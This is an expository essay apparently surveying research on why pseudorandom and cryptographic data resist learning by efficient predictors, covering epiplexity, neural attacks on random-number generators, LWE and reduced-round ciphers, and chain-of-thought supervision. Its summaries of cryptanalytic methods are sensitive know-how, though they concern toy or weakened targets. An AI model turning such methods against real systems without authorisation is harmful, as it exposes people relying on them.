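The list of primes is hard to predict only because of the order of the numbers in each line. In the line "7, 13, 91", nobody can predict the two primes, but multiplying them gives the 91. If the line is "91, 7, 13" instead, the model has to factor 91 to predict the 7, and can then divide to get the 13. Factoring is easy when the numbers are this small. When the primes have several hundred digits, multiplying them is still easy, but no known method can efficiently factor their product.

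Classical information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, does not capture this difference. It measures the unpredictability of data by their entropy, the lowest average loss that any predictor could achieve with unlimited computation. The entropy of X plus the entropy of Y given X always equals the entropy of Y plus the entropy of X given Y, so the line contains the same information whichever comes first.

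Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved how much the order of a string can increase the loss of a predictor with limited computation. Their string is the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches an n-bit seed to 2n bits, followed by the seed itself. With a 128-bit seed, the string has 384 bits but only 128 bits of entropy, because the seed determines the rest. If the seed came first, an efficient model could reach the minimum loss of 128 bits by computing the output from the seed. With the output first, every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss of at least nearly n bits once n is large, which suggests a total loss of 256 bits or more for the 384-bit string. A predictor that did noticeably better would give higher probabilities to the generator's outputs than to random strings, so it could be used to tell them apart.

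A compression program, by contrast, can discard the first 256 bits, keep the seed, and rebuild the string later by running the generator. This compresses the string perfectly and is quick in both directions, but it doesn't help predict the string from left to right. People who work on language models often treat prediction and compression as the same thing, and Mazor and colleagues showed when that is correct. An efficient predictor is equivalent, to within 2 bits of average loss, to an efficient compressor that preserves alphabetical order, meaning that if one string comes before another, so does its compressed form. Keeping only the seed scrambles that order. Data can therefore have a short description that is easy to use but doesn't make the data predictable.

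Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proved a similar result for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that rearrange the n-bit strings. An efficient model does worse when the function's output comes before its input, by a margin that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. This guaranteed gap is much smaller than n bits, but the result doesn't require the function's output to be longer than its input.

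They also trained networks on both orders, using a cellular automaton called rule 30, which is a ring of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Eight rounds of these changes turn the starting row into the final row. A network that saw the starting row learned to predict the final row as well as possible, but networks that saw the final row persistently fell short of the best possible prediction of the starting row.

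Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30 as a function that experts believe to be one-way, but eight rounds on a ring are easy to undo. Given a row and a guess at two adjacent cells in the previous row, the rule determines the next cell to the left, then the next, and so on around the ring. There are only four possible guesses, so each row has at most four predecessors, and going back eight rounds means following at most 4^8 = 65,536 branches. The experiment shows that the order of the data affects what a network learns. It is not an example of cryptographic hardness, because an algorithm that recovers the starting row exists, even though the networks failed to find one.

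Models sometimes learn more from data presented in the order that is harder to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from the website Lichess, written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. Working out the final position only requires applying each move in turn. When the position comes first, a model has to infer how a game could have reached it. Models trained on this version had a higher loss but, by the researchers' estimate, also learned more structure. The difference disappeared when little compute was used, perhaps because small models learned only surface statistics that both versions share. A model can make partial progress on the chess task, unlike on predicting the output of a secure generator.

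### Is cryptography the only obstacle?

If one-way functions did not exist, ciphers would fail, but every source of data that an efficient program can generate would have an efficient next-bit predictor that is almost as good as possible. Mazor and colleagues credit Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby with the 1989 result on prediction.

The idea of the proof is simple. The source is a program that turns random coin flips into text. Given the text so far, the predictor looks for coin flips that would have made the program write it, runs the program on those flips, and sees what comes next. Repeating this many times gives a probability for each continuation. For the list of primes, the coin flips select the two primes, so finding them from the product means factoring it. In general the predictor has to invert the function that takes coin flips to the beginning of a text, and if one-way functions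 do not exist, it can do this for typical texts. (It needs a typical set of coin flips and not an eccentric one, which the proof arranges with some extra machinery.)

If one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor is near-optimal on a source that emits the generator's output followed by its seed. So efficient predictors can be near-optimal on every efficiently generated source exactly when one-way functions do not exist. Here, "one-way" requires a function to be hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths, which is slightly weaker than the usual requirement.

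In 1993, Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved a parallel result for average-case learning from labelled examples. If one-way functions do not exist, then for any efficient way of picking a target function at random, some efficient algorithm learns typical targets from examples. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) presents a version of the argument that turns a test for randomness into a learner, which is the reverse of the proof in the previous section.

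Suppose it takes 1,000 random bits to pick the target.

1. Write a program that uses those bits to pick a target, takes 2,000 random inputs, and outputs all the inputs followed by their 2,000 labels. The output is 1,000 bits longer than the randomness that went in, so the program is a candidate pseudorandom generator.
2. Without one-way functions there are no pseudorandom generators, so some efficient test distinguishes this output from random bits.
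3. Replace the genuine labels with coin flips, one at a time. The test behaves differently at the two ends of this process, so at some point the replacement of a single label must make a difference.
4. To predict a new label, put the new input at that position and see how the test reacts to each possible label.

The resulting advantage can be tiny. If the test distinguishes the two cases by 10 percentage points, the guaranteed accuracy for 2,000 labels is 50.0025%. Blum and colleagues got accurate predictions using a different argument, which inverts a suitable function directly.

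These results imply that when an efficient process generates both the targets and the inputs, cryptography is the only obstacle in principle to learning typical targets efficiently. If no efficient algorithm can learn them, then one-way functions exist, and people could build ciphers from them. Learning is therefore possible in any world without one-way functions, even one where hard problems are common but nobody can produce one together with its solution.

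However, the polynomial-time algorithm that the theorems guarantee may still be too slow to use. It may also differ for each source and be built with knowledge of the program that generates the data, which a developer who trains on text does not have. Goldberg and colleagues consider a much stronger ability, a single algorithm that extrapolates every source given only limits on the length and running time of the source's program. Such an algorithm would exist if computers could solve typical instances of every NP problem efficiently, but its existence is not known to follow from the absence of one-way functions alone.

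Here, "possible" means possible for the best algorithm, which may not be gradient descent. For example, gradient descent fails to learn noiseless parities, even though they have no cryptographic protection. The result therefore doesn't imply that a network will learn everything except ciphers.

If one-way functions exist, some efficiently generated sources are unpredictable, but this does not tell us how many of the sources people care about are unpredictable. It is therefore also easy to read the result too pessimistically. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the success of machine learning does not conflict with secure cryptography, because nobody has shown that practical methods can learn arbitrary circuits, and they can succeed without doing so.

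### What a model can learn from pseudorandom data

Text contains some pseudorandom data, such as encrypted messages, hashes and randomly generated access keys. Finzi and colleagues describe what a model can get from this data by splitting the information in a dataset into two parts, defined relative to an observer with limited computing time.

Fix a time limit T, and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible datasets, and generate datasets with those probabilities, within that limit. For each program, add its length in bits, |P|, to its average loss on the data, E[log 1/P(X)]. Let P* be the program with the smallest total. Then

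epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|, and

time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure in the data that is worth writing into the model. Time-bounded entropy is the amount that still looks random once the model has that structure. A million fair coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best model is a very short program that predicts 50-50 every time. An endlessly repeated pattern has little of either, while a large collection of chess games has a lot of both.

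Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure generator falls into the same category as the coin flips. Let n be the length of the output in bits, and let ε be the largest advantage any efficient test has in telling the output from random bits. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the entropy is greater than n − 2 − nε and at most n + c, while the epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. Suppose the generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is 128 bits, but its entropy for an efficient observer is about a million bits, and the structure worth learning fits into a program of constant size. This is true even if the observer knows exactly how the generator works, as long as it doesn't know the seed.

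Outside such clean cases nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. One rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The area is zero if the loss never falls and small if it drops at once and then stays flat. A long, steady decline gives a large area, which indicates that the network kept storing useful information.

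One experiment tested this on three cellular automata. The network was given a random row of 64 cells and trained to predict the row after 48 rounds. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the loss fell quickly to its minimum. Under rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, it fell slowly throughout training. Under rule 30 it did not fall at all, so the estimate was maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Yet a ten-line program can compute the rule 30 answer with only 64 × 48 = 3,072 applications of the rule. The network, trained in that way, did not find this structure. A flat loss curve can therefore mean either that there is nothing to learn or that the method cannot learn it.

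For a secure generator, the first explanation is correct. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) proved that if an efficient model fits the generator's output at least as well as coin flipping does, the model must be almost identical to coin flipping. Efficient models here include networks that reason at length or write and run code, however long they took to train.

The proof compares the model's average loss on two kinds of string. On the generator's outputs, the loss is at most n bits, by assumption. On truly random strings it must be nearly the same, or else the loss would be a test that tells the two apart. But a model's average loss on truly random strings is always at least n bits, and it comes close to n only if the model spreads its probability almost evenly over all strings. For example, if a generator stretches 128 bits to 1,000, a perfect predictor with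 unlimited time would have an average loss of 128 bits, while coin flipping would have a loss of 1,000. No efficient model closes any noticeable part of that 872-bit gap. Optimal training on this data therefore produces a model that treats the output as noise, rather than one that has partly broken the generator. Fortnow thinks models cope with complexity in general this way, by representing what they cannot compute as chance.

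His last example returns to the dispute about what a loss function rewards. The training data is a long list of pairs, each an encrypted 128-bit block followed by the original, all under one secret AES key. A model without the key has a loss of about 256 bits per pair. A model with the key built into its weights could decrypt each block, so its loss would be about 128 bits. Over a hundred million pairs, storing the 128-bit key would reduce the total loss by about 12.8 billion bits. A small model with much lower loss therefore exists, but if AES is secure, no feasible training procedure can find it from the pairs, because any procedure that did would be an attack on AES.

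## How far do trained networks get on pseudorandom and cryptographic data?

If the theorems' assumptions hold, no network should be able to learn a secure cipher from its inputs and outputs. That has little bearing on weaker targets, or on how quickly training gets harder as a target gets stronger. Researchers have trained networks on parities, on the random-number generators in ordinary software, and on encryption schemes with weakened secrets or missing rounds. Some of the most striking successes involve data that merely look random, so interpreting each result requires knowing whether anyone believed the target was secure.

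### Parities with a few secret bits

Gradient descent gets nowhere with a parity on 25 bits out of 50, but a parity on 3 bits out of 50 gives it a much stronger signal. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, measured how training time grows with the number of secret bits. They trained several kinds of network on parities with k secret positions among n bits, and on small instances the number of training steps grew roughly as n^k. Ignoring constants, that is 125,000 steps for 3 positions out of 50, about 6 million for 4 and about 310 million for 5. The cost of trying every subset grows in much the same way, and so does the theoretical minimum for methods that work from averages. (Without noise, none of these parities is secure, because Gaussian elimination solves them all.)

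In these runs the loss stays flat for most of the training and then drops suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes steady progress during the flat period rather than finding the answer by luck. The gradient is slightly different for the weights attached to the secret positions, and this difference accumulates over training long before accuracy improves. So a flat loss curve may also mean that the experimenter stopped too early.

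*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that wider networks learn sparse parities from fewer examples. Each extra hidden unit is another chance to start close to the secret subset, so width works as a kind of parallel search. Width, data and training steps can partly replace one another, but reducing one requires more of another.

### Generators that nobody meant to be secure

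Most software gets its random numbers from generators designed for speed. The simplest is the linear congruential generator, which multiplies the previous number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence from 7 starts 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and goes through all 16 possible values before it repeats.

This generator is insecure at any size. Suppose you know *m* is 16 and you see the consecutive outputs 7, 6, 1. The first step changes the number by −1 and the second by −5. Each change is *a* times the previous one, modulo 16, so *a* is 5, and you can then solve for *c*. Three consecutive outputs are always enough to find *a* and *c* when *m* is a known power of two and the generator visits every value.

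Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences with many different values of a and c. They tested the models on values of a and c that weren't used in training, so a model had to infer each new generator from the numbers in its input. With a fixed modulus, two-layer models reached 100% accuracy at moduli up to 2^32. When the modulus was also new, a six-layer model reached at least 60% accuracy at moduli up to 2^16.

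The researchers also found that the models relied on the last binary digits of these sequences, which repeat quickly. In the example above, the remainders on division by 4 run 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, so each number has the same last two binary digits as the number four steps before it. It shares its last three with the number eight steps before it. The models' accuracy jumped each time the visible sequence passed a power of two in length, and the number of outputs they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of m. This regularity is real, but using it is much less efficient than the algebraic method, which needs three outputs.

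Permuted congruential generators hide this weakness. They run the same recurrence on a hidden number, called the state, but output only some of its bits, after combining and rotating them. NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, uses one by default, with a 128-bit state and 64-bit outputs. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) describes the family as non-cryptographic. The family's designer aimed for speed and good statistical quality.

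Tao and Barkeshli trained models on small versions of the generators, with moduli from 2^14 to 2^22. With a modulus of 2^16, models trained on one type of generator were almost perfectly accurate after 128 outputs of a new sequence. A single model trained on several types at once passed 90% accuracy on all of them by the 512th output, although its input didn't identify the type. The largest run, with a modulus of 2^22, used a model with 52 million parameters and a dataset of about 5 billion numbers, and took about 12 hours on two graphics processors. The model reached 93% accuracy by output 1,279.

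Even when the model was given only the top bit of each number from a plain congruential generator with a 16-bit state, it predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy. The unknown state and constants amount to about 45 bits, so the 255 earlier bits contain more than enough information to determine them, but the model still had to find a usable method of prediction.

Two things got harder as the modulus grew. The number of outputs needed for 90% accuracy followed a simple law,

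L = ½√m,

which gives 128 outputs at 2^16, 256 at 2^18 and 1,024 at 2^22. Training also began to stall. At 2^20, a model trained from scratch was still only 4% accurate at the 640th output after 75,000 steps. The researchers then started from a model already trained at 2^18 and mixed in 1% of sequences from the smaller modulus, reducing that share to zero during training. With the same number of steps, accuracy at the same position reached 97%. The smaller model had already organised the possible outputs by their patterns of zeros, in a way that ignores rotation, and this organisation carried over to the larger problem. Because the budget was fixed, the stall shows that direct training is slow at this size. It doesn't show that direct training would never succeed.

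Tao and Barkeshli point out that their models go beyond the published attacks, which assume that the attacker knows the multiplier. The instances are small, however. They estimate that brute force over every multiplier, increment and state takes about 3.75 × m^2.5 operations. At m = 2^22 this is about 1.4 × 10^17, or roughly four hours on a processor that performs ten trillion simple operations a second. The transformer's main advantage is that, once trained, it predicts each new sequence with little computation, while brute force has to repeat the search.

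### What would NumPy's generator take?

For NumPy's 128-bit state, the law gives ½ × 2^64 = 2^63 outputs, or about 9 × 10^18. Generating them at a billion per second would take about 290 years, and they would fill 74 million terabytes. A transformer would also have to compare each output with all the earlier ones, or about 2^125 pairs.

Tao and Barkeshli cite a classical attack that recovers this generator's state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 processor hours, if the attacker knows the multiplier. The 2^63 figure is therefore not a security level for the generator. The law describes the method their models learned, and a better method need not follow it.

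The extrapolation is unreliable even for transformers. The measurements cover moduli that differ by a factor of 2^8, and NumPy's modulus is 2^106 times the largest of them. The exponent also depends on what counts as success. If the model only has to beat random guessing by a fixed multiple, the required context grows roughly as the cube root of m. Ignoring constants, that gives about 7 trillion outputs for NumPy, around a millionth of 2^63. Larger models also needed only half as many outputs as smaller ones at 2^16. But the task could also be harder than the extrapolation suggests, because training stalled at 2^20 unless it also used smaller moduli, and nobody knows whether that would keep working for another hundred doublings.

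So the law usefully describes how quickly the resources needed by one approach grow, but I put very little weight on the number 2^63 itself.

*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) reports that a transformer simulating the Mersenne Twister, another common generator that was never meant to be secure, reached near-perfect accuracy on its training data. That data consisted of at most 4,096 sequences, which a 12-layer network can memorise. The distinguisher proof depends on accuracy on unseen data, which this result doesn't measure.

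### Learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE) is a close relative of noisy parity that cryptographers believe is secure at the right size. The secret is a list of n whole numbers. Each example consists of n random whole numbers between 0 and q − 1 and a label. Each random number is multiplied by the matching secret entry, and the label is the remainder after dividing the sum of these products, plus a small random error, by q. For example, if q = 17, the secret is (1, 0, 1) and the random numbers are (5, 9, 14), the products add up to 19, which leaves a remainder of 2. With an error of 1, the label is 3.

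Kyber, which the US standards institute NIST standardised in 2024 to withstand quantum computers, is based on a structured version of this problem. Kyber's smallest version has 512 secret entries and q = 3,329. The entries are small numbers, and on average about 350 of them are not zero.

Since 2022, a group of researchers largely at Meta has attacked LWE with transformers. The method, called SALSA, trains a new model for each secret:

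1. Collect examples that share one secret.
2. Train a transformer to predict the label from the random numbers.
3. Once its predictions beat chance, probe it. Add q/2 to one of the inputs. If the matching secret entry is 1, the prediction should shift by about q/2, and if the entry is 0, it should stay put.
4. Check the recovered secret against the data.

This is the argument from the hardness proofs put into practice, since a model that predicts at all well gives away the key.

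*SALSA* (2022), the first version, was a proof of concept and did not claim to attack real-world LWE. It handled secrets with up to 128 entries, only three or four of them nonzero. A computer can test all 341,376 ways to choose 3 positions out of 128 almost instantly.

*SALSA PICANTE* (2023) added a preparation step that later versions have kept. Lattice reduction, a standard tool of classical cryptanalysis, combines the examples into new ones whose random numbers are mostly small, but it also makes the errors larger. Small numbers help because the networks have most trouble when the sum wraps around q many times, and small numbers rarely add up to more than q. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* that *SALSA PICANTE* recovered secrets with 60 nonzero entries out of 350.

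That experiment used a q of about 2^32, and a large q makes LWE much easier, so the result is a smaller step towards real cryptography than it sounds. *NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) tried the same setting without a transformer. It treated the sums that wrap around as outliers and fitted a linear model designed to tolerate them. This recovered a secret with 175 nonzero entries out of 350 in 17.5 hours, compared with about 307 hours for the transformer attack. Evidently, most of the transformer attack's success came from lattice reduction.

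*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison for secrets at the size of real systems. They used Kyber's 512 entries and its real modulus, but made the secrets sparse so that the attacks could succeed. Their transformer attack recovered one secret out of ten with 9 nonzero entries. A non-neural method called Cool and Cruel, which searches for the hardest part of the secret by brute force, recovered a secret with 11. The transformer attack used about 3,200 processors to prepare data, 20 times as many as Cool and Cruel.

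Real Kyber secrets are far less sparse than this. The chance that a randomly generated one has 11 or fewer nonzero entries is below 1 in 10^200. Sparse secrets appear in some proposals for homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. Wenger and colleagues mention one with 64 nonzero entries out of 16,384. The attacks are more relevant to these proposals, and are a good reason to be careful with sparse secrets.

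Wenger and colleagues also recovered much denser secrets when a poor random-number generator had produced the public numbers. So an apparent success against a hard problem can come from a flaw in the experimenter's data.

*Cool + Cruel = Dual, and new benchmarks for sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2025) showed that an older classical attack, with its parameters chosen correctly, outperforms the winner of that benchmark, Cool and Cruel, in the benchmark's own settings. The benchmark had therefore understated the strength of classical methods.

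### The newest LWE results

Lattice reduction shrinks most of the random numbers but leaves some at full size, and researchers call the matching secret entries "cruel". Until this year, the transformer attacks had only recovered secrets with at most three nonzero cruel entries, and this seemed to be a firm limit. A plausible explanation was that, as with parities, a nearly correct solution predicts little better than a wrong one. Even if a model has found all but one of the nonzero cruel entries, the missing term still scrambles the sum almost completely.

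Alfarano and colleagues raised the limit to eight. They used much larger training sets, repeated each example many times, and recovered the easier entries with a better statistical method. Repetition helped a lot, but making the model larger did not. In tests on one secret, doubling the training cut the number of guesses needed to find the cruel entries by about 38% if every example was new, and by about 74% if each example was used 50 times.

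| Setting (secret entries, size of q) | Earlier neural attacks | Cool and Cruel | Alfarano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 entries, 12 bits | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| 256 entries, 20 bits | 33 | not reported | 70 |
| 512 entries, 28 bits | not reported | 12 | 12 |
| 512 entries, 41 bits | 63 | 60 | 75 |

Each figure is the largest number of nonzero entries in a recovered secret made of zeros and ones. The first row has a 12-bit modulus like Kyber's but half as many entries as Kyber's smallest version, and its best result is 14 nonzero entries out of 256. The higher figures all come from larger moduli. The attack also became more reliable. With 256 entries, a 20-bit modulus and 33 nonzero entries, Alfarano and colleagues expect to recover 98% of secrets, compared with 33% for the earlier neural attack.

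The paper compares its results with Cool and Cruel, but not with the classical attack that has since beaten it, so it is unclear whether the transformer is now ahead. Preparing the data took about 42 million processor hours, or some 4,800 years on a single processor. Nearly all of that time went into one dataset, and artificial data that took less computation to prepare gave similar results.

Their cleanest experiment leaves out lattice reduction altogether, so that the network has to do all the work. It uses secrets with 64 entries.

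| Nonzero entries | Possible secrets | Smallest successful training run with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 635,376 | 4 million examples, 4 times each |
| 5 | 7.6 million | 20 million examples, 20 times each |
| 6 | 75 million | 50 million examples, 20 times each |

The researchers tried only a few dataset sizes and counted a run as a success if it recovered at least one of three secrets, so the growth rate is a rough estimate. But in the last row, finding one secret among 75 million candidates took a billion training examples, and exhaustive search would be much faster.

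An apparent limit on what networks can learn may disappear with a different training recipe, so I think the old limit of three was weak evidence of how hard the problem itself is. But the improvement extended the attack from very sparse secrets to slightly less sparse ones, and the resources needed still rise steeply with each extra nonzero entry.

### Ciphers with rounds removed

A block cipher such as AES scrambles its input by repeating a simple step, called a round, many times. One or two rounds are easy to break. Designers use more rounds than the best attack they know of can break, so cryptanalysts measure progress by how many rounds they can break.

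In 2019 Aron Gohr applied neural networks to differential cryptanalysis, a technique in which the attacker encrypts pairs of inputs with a chosen difference and looks for traces of that difference in the outputs. He trained a network to tell such output pairs from random ones for Speck32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers*, a 2026 paper on reducing the computation such networks need, reports that his network worked on seven rounds and supported an attack that recovered key material from an 11-round version.

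The network in this kind of attack learns a statistical flaw in the cipher's public design, not how to encrypt under one hidden key. Its training pairs come from many random keys, so the attacker can produce as many as needed. To find a key, the attacker guesses the part used in the last round, undoes that round, and checks whether the network classifies the result as non-random. A correct guess should make the flaw easier to detect. Standard techniques extend the attack to more rounds.

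Later researchers have extended the approach to other ciphers. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks* (2025) used pairs of inputs related by rotating their bits, and gave the network several pairs at a time. Its networks detected a flaw in 14 rounds of Simon32/64, three more than earlier networks of this type, and in 17 rounds of Simeck32/64, two more than before. It also recovered keys from a 17-round version of Simeck. The full versions of both ciphers have 32 rounds.

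An attack on 17 of 32 rounds is usually less than halfway to breaking the cipher, because each round mixes the data further and weakens whatever trace the earlier ones left, making the last rounds far harder to attack than the first. These ciphers are also deliberately small, with keys half as long as the shortest AES keys. Still, neural distinguishers are probably the most useful result in this area for working cryptanalysts, because they do one part of an existing attack well and don't have to learn the whole cipher from examples.

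### What would a larger budget buy?

The experiments used modest resources. A typical LWE model trained for about five days on one older graphics processor, and the largest generator model was tiny compared with a modern language model. An AI developer could use millions of times more compute, so these failures may simply reflect the small scale of the experiments.

| Target | Largest success by training on examples | Full-size version | Is the full-size version believed secure? |
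|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted generator | 22-bit state | 128-bit state in NumPy | No |
| LWE with Kyber's smallest size and modulus | 9 nonzero entries out of 512 | About 350 out of 512 | Yes |
| Speck32/64 | 7 rounds for the network, 11 for the whole attack | 22 rounds | No practical shortcut is known, but the key is short |
| Simeck32/64 | 17 rounds | 32 rounds | No practical shortcut is known, but the key is short |

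More spending on training would certainly raise the figures in the second column, by amounts that depend on how fast the required computation grows. For parities on 1,000 bits, if training time keeps growing as n^k, a million times more training would add two secret positions. For permuted generators, the computation needed to run a transformer grows in proportion to m once the sequences are long. If the square-root law held, a million times more computation would add about 20 bits to the state, taking it from 22 to 42. For LWE there is no growth law reliable enough to extrapolate, but going from 11 to 12 nonzero entries out of 512 multiplies the number of ways to place them by about 42.

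None of these experiments learned a full-size target that cryptographers believe to be secure. The theorems predict this, but the confirmation is weaker than it might seem, because researchers choose targets they have some hope of breaking, and a paper reporting that a network learned nothing about AES would be of little interest. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work.

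The full-size NumPy generator is far beyond what these transformers can learn from examples, but people can break it by reading its published description and working out an attack. Someone forecasting from the training experiments alone would have judged it safe.

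## Why do worked steps make a hard function learnable?

In most of the experiments so far, a network received only inputs and final answers and had to work out the steps between them. This is called end-to-end supervision. Much of the text that language models train on, such as textbooks, forum posts and program logs, also records the steps that lead to an answer. Training on those steps is called chain-of-thought supervision, and it can make a function easy to learn even when no efficient algorithm can learn it from answers alone.

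Suppose the function to be learned is the parity of the bits at 25 secret positions out of 50, and a teacher who knows the positions adds 25 running parities to each example. The first is the bit at the first secret position, the second is the parity of the first two secret bits, and so on up to the label. For secret positions 1, 3 and 4 and the input 10110, the running parities would be 1, 0, 1.

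The learner can now look for one position at a time. It compares the first running parity with each of the 50 input bits. The right bit matches in every example, while a wrong one matches in about half of them. Two neighbouring running parities differ exactly when the newly added bit is 1, so comparing their difference with each input bit finds each later position in the same way. This takes 25 × 50 = 1,250 comparisons, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check up to 1.26 × 10^14 subsets. Twenty examples are nearly always enough, because the chance that any wrong bit matches in all twenty is at most 25 × 49 / 2^20, or about 0.1%.

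This method still works well when the running parities are noisy. If each one is independently wrong 10% of the time, the difference between two neighbouring parities still matches the correct input bit 82% of the time, and about 200 examples are enough to distinguish that from the 50% expected by chance. Each test uses only two unreliable values, whereas Gaussian elimination has to combine about 25.

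Worked steps also help gradient descent, because a partly correct guess now has a lower loss than a completely wrong one. A network that has found the first ten positions gets the first ten running parities right, so its loss is already lower and training has a gradient to follow.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the teacher skips steps:

| Values shown with each example | New secret bits per value | Candidates to test |
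|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.6 million |
| 2 | 12 or 13 | 480 billion |
| 1 (the label) | 25 | 126 trillion |

### From lessons to traces

The idea is almost as old as the hardness results. Valiant had argued that one-way functions make general circuits unlearnable. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) asked how a helpful teacher could make them learnable. Their teacher breaks the target into logic gates and teaches one gate per lesson.

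The example is a simplified version of the US tax rule for who counts as a dependant. The whole rule is taught in seven short definitions, including "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college". Each new definition uses "and" or "or" to join two things the learner already knows, so there are few enough candidates to check one by one.

Rivest and Sloan also considered giving the learner every intermediate value with every example. They called this the "easy but trivial way" and found it unsatisfying because it demands so much help from the teacher. In their protocol, the examples in each lesson are labeled for only one concept. The learner must work out the values of earlier concepts for itself, so a mistake in one lesson could cause mistakes in the next. To prevent this, the learner keeps every definition that fits the data so far and uses an example only when all of them agree on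 it. The finished program never gives a wrong answer and rarely says "I don't know".

Language models often get the easy way for free, because people already write out their working.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved the first positive guarantee of this kind for neural networks. They studied the task of computing the parity of a secret half of the input bits. Their training data also include the parities of pairs of secret bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the full parity. With these intermediate labels, a simple recurrent network learns the parity in a polynomial number of gradient updates. The same argument covers every function computable in polynomial time, if the data include the value of each gate in a circuit for it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn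 to predict some of these functions noticeably better than chance from inputs and final answers alone.

The proof has to account for errors in a trained model's earlier steps, because the model builds on them. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, each measured when the earlier steps are correct. A model that makes 25 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each therefore gives a wrong final answer at most 2.5% of the time.

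They also tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. On parities with 32-bit inputs, it learned nothing from answers alone in over 2 million training steps, but learned easily with the intermediate labels. There are only about 601 million ways to choose 16 positions out of 32, so a computer could have tested them all. The experiment shows that worked steps let a training method succeed on a small problem where it had been failing, which is a more modest result than the theorem.

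The network itself can be very simple. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied predictors that only take a weighted sum of the tokens so far. One such predictor cannot tell whether two bits a and b differ, which is a parity on two bits. Two in a row can:

1. Write c = 1 if a + b is at least 2, and c = 0 otherwise.
2. Write the answer 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

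If both bits are 1, then c is 1, the sum in the second step is 0, and the answer is 0, which is correct. Malach proved that linear predictors can learn to approximate any function a computer can evaluate efficiently, given the right set of traces. In one of his experiments, a network with 775 million parameters and no attention, trained on worked steps, multiplied four-digit numbers about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters.

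Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a function needs its length complexity. A richer class of predictors can use fewer tokens but needs more data or computation. For parities on n bits, he reduced the number to about log n, whereas Wies and colleagues needed a number proportional to n. He also stressed that learning from worked steps requires somebody to supply long sequences that spell out the target's internal computation, which is often impractical.

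### One rule applied many times

Malach's theory allows a different predictor at every step, so the amount of data required grows with the number of steps. But a language model uses the same weights for every token. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from these shared weights.

In this framework, a next-token rule f takes a string of tokens and produces one more. The model appends that token to the string and repeats the process until it has applied f T times. The last token is the answer, and the tokens generated before it are the worked steps. The learner knows that f belongs to a class F, but not which member of F it is.

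Learning from answers alone can be hard even when the rules in F are very simple. Joshi and colleagues considered rules that take a weighted sum of the last d bits and output 1 if it reaches a threshold. A model can simulate any shallow threshold circuit by applying one such rule repeatedly, and Kearns and Valiant had shown that those circuits are hard to learn if RSA is secure. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the answers much better than chance, whatever form its hypothesis takes.

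From full traces, the same functions are efficiently learnable. The proof goes as follows.

1. Cut each trace into T small examples. Each consists of the beginning of the trace and the token that comes next, so m traces give mT examples.
2. Find a rule in F that fits all of them. For weighted sums, each example is a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time.
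3. Given only a training input, this rule reproduces the whole trace, because it produces the right token at every point along it.
4. Now consider a bad rule, whose trace differs from the true one on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It matches m random traces with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule in F does so is at most |F| × e^(−εm).
5. This is at most δ when m is at least (1/ε) × (ln |F| + ln (1/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule from step 2 is then not a bad one. Whenever it produces the right trace it also produces the right answer, so its error is at most ε.

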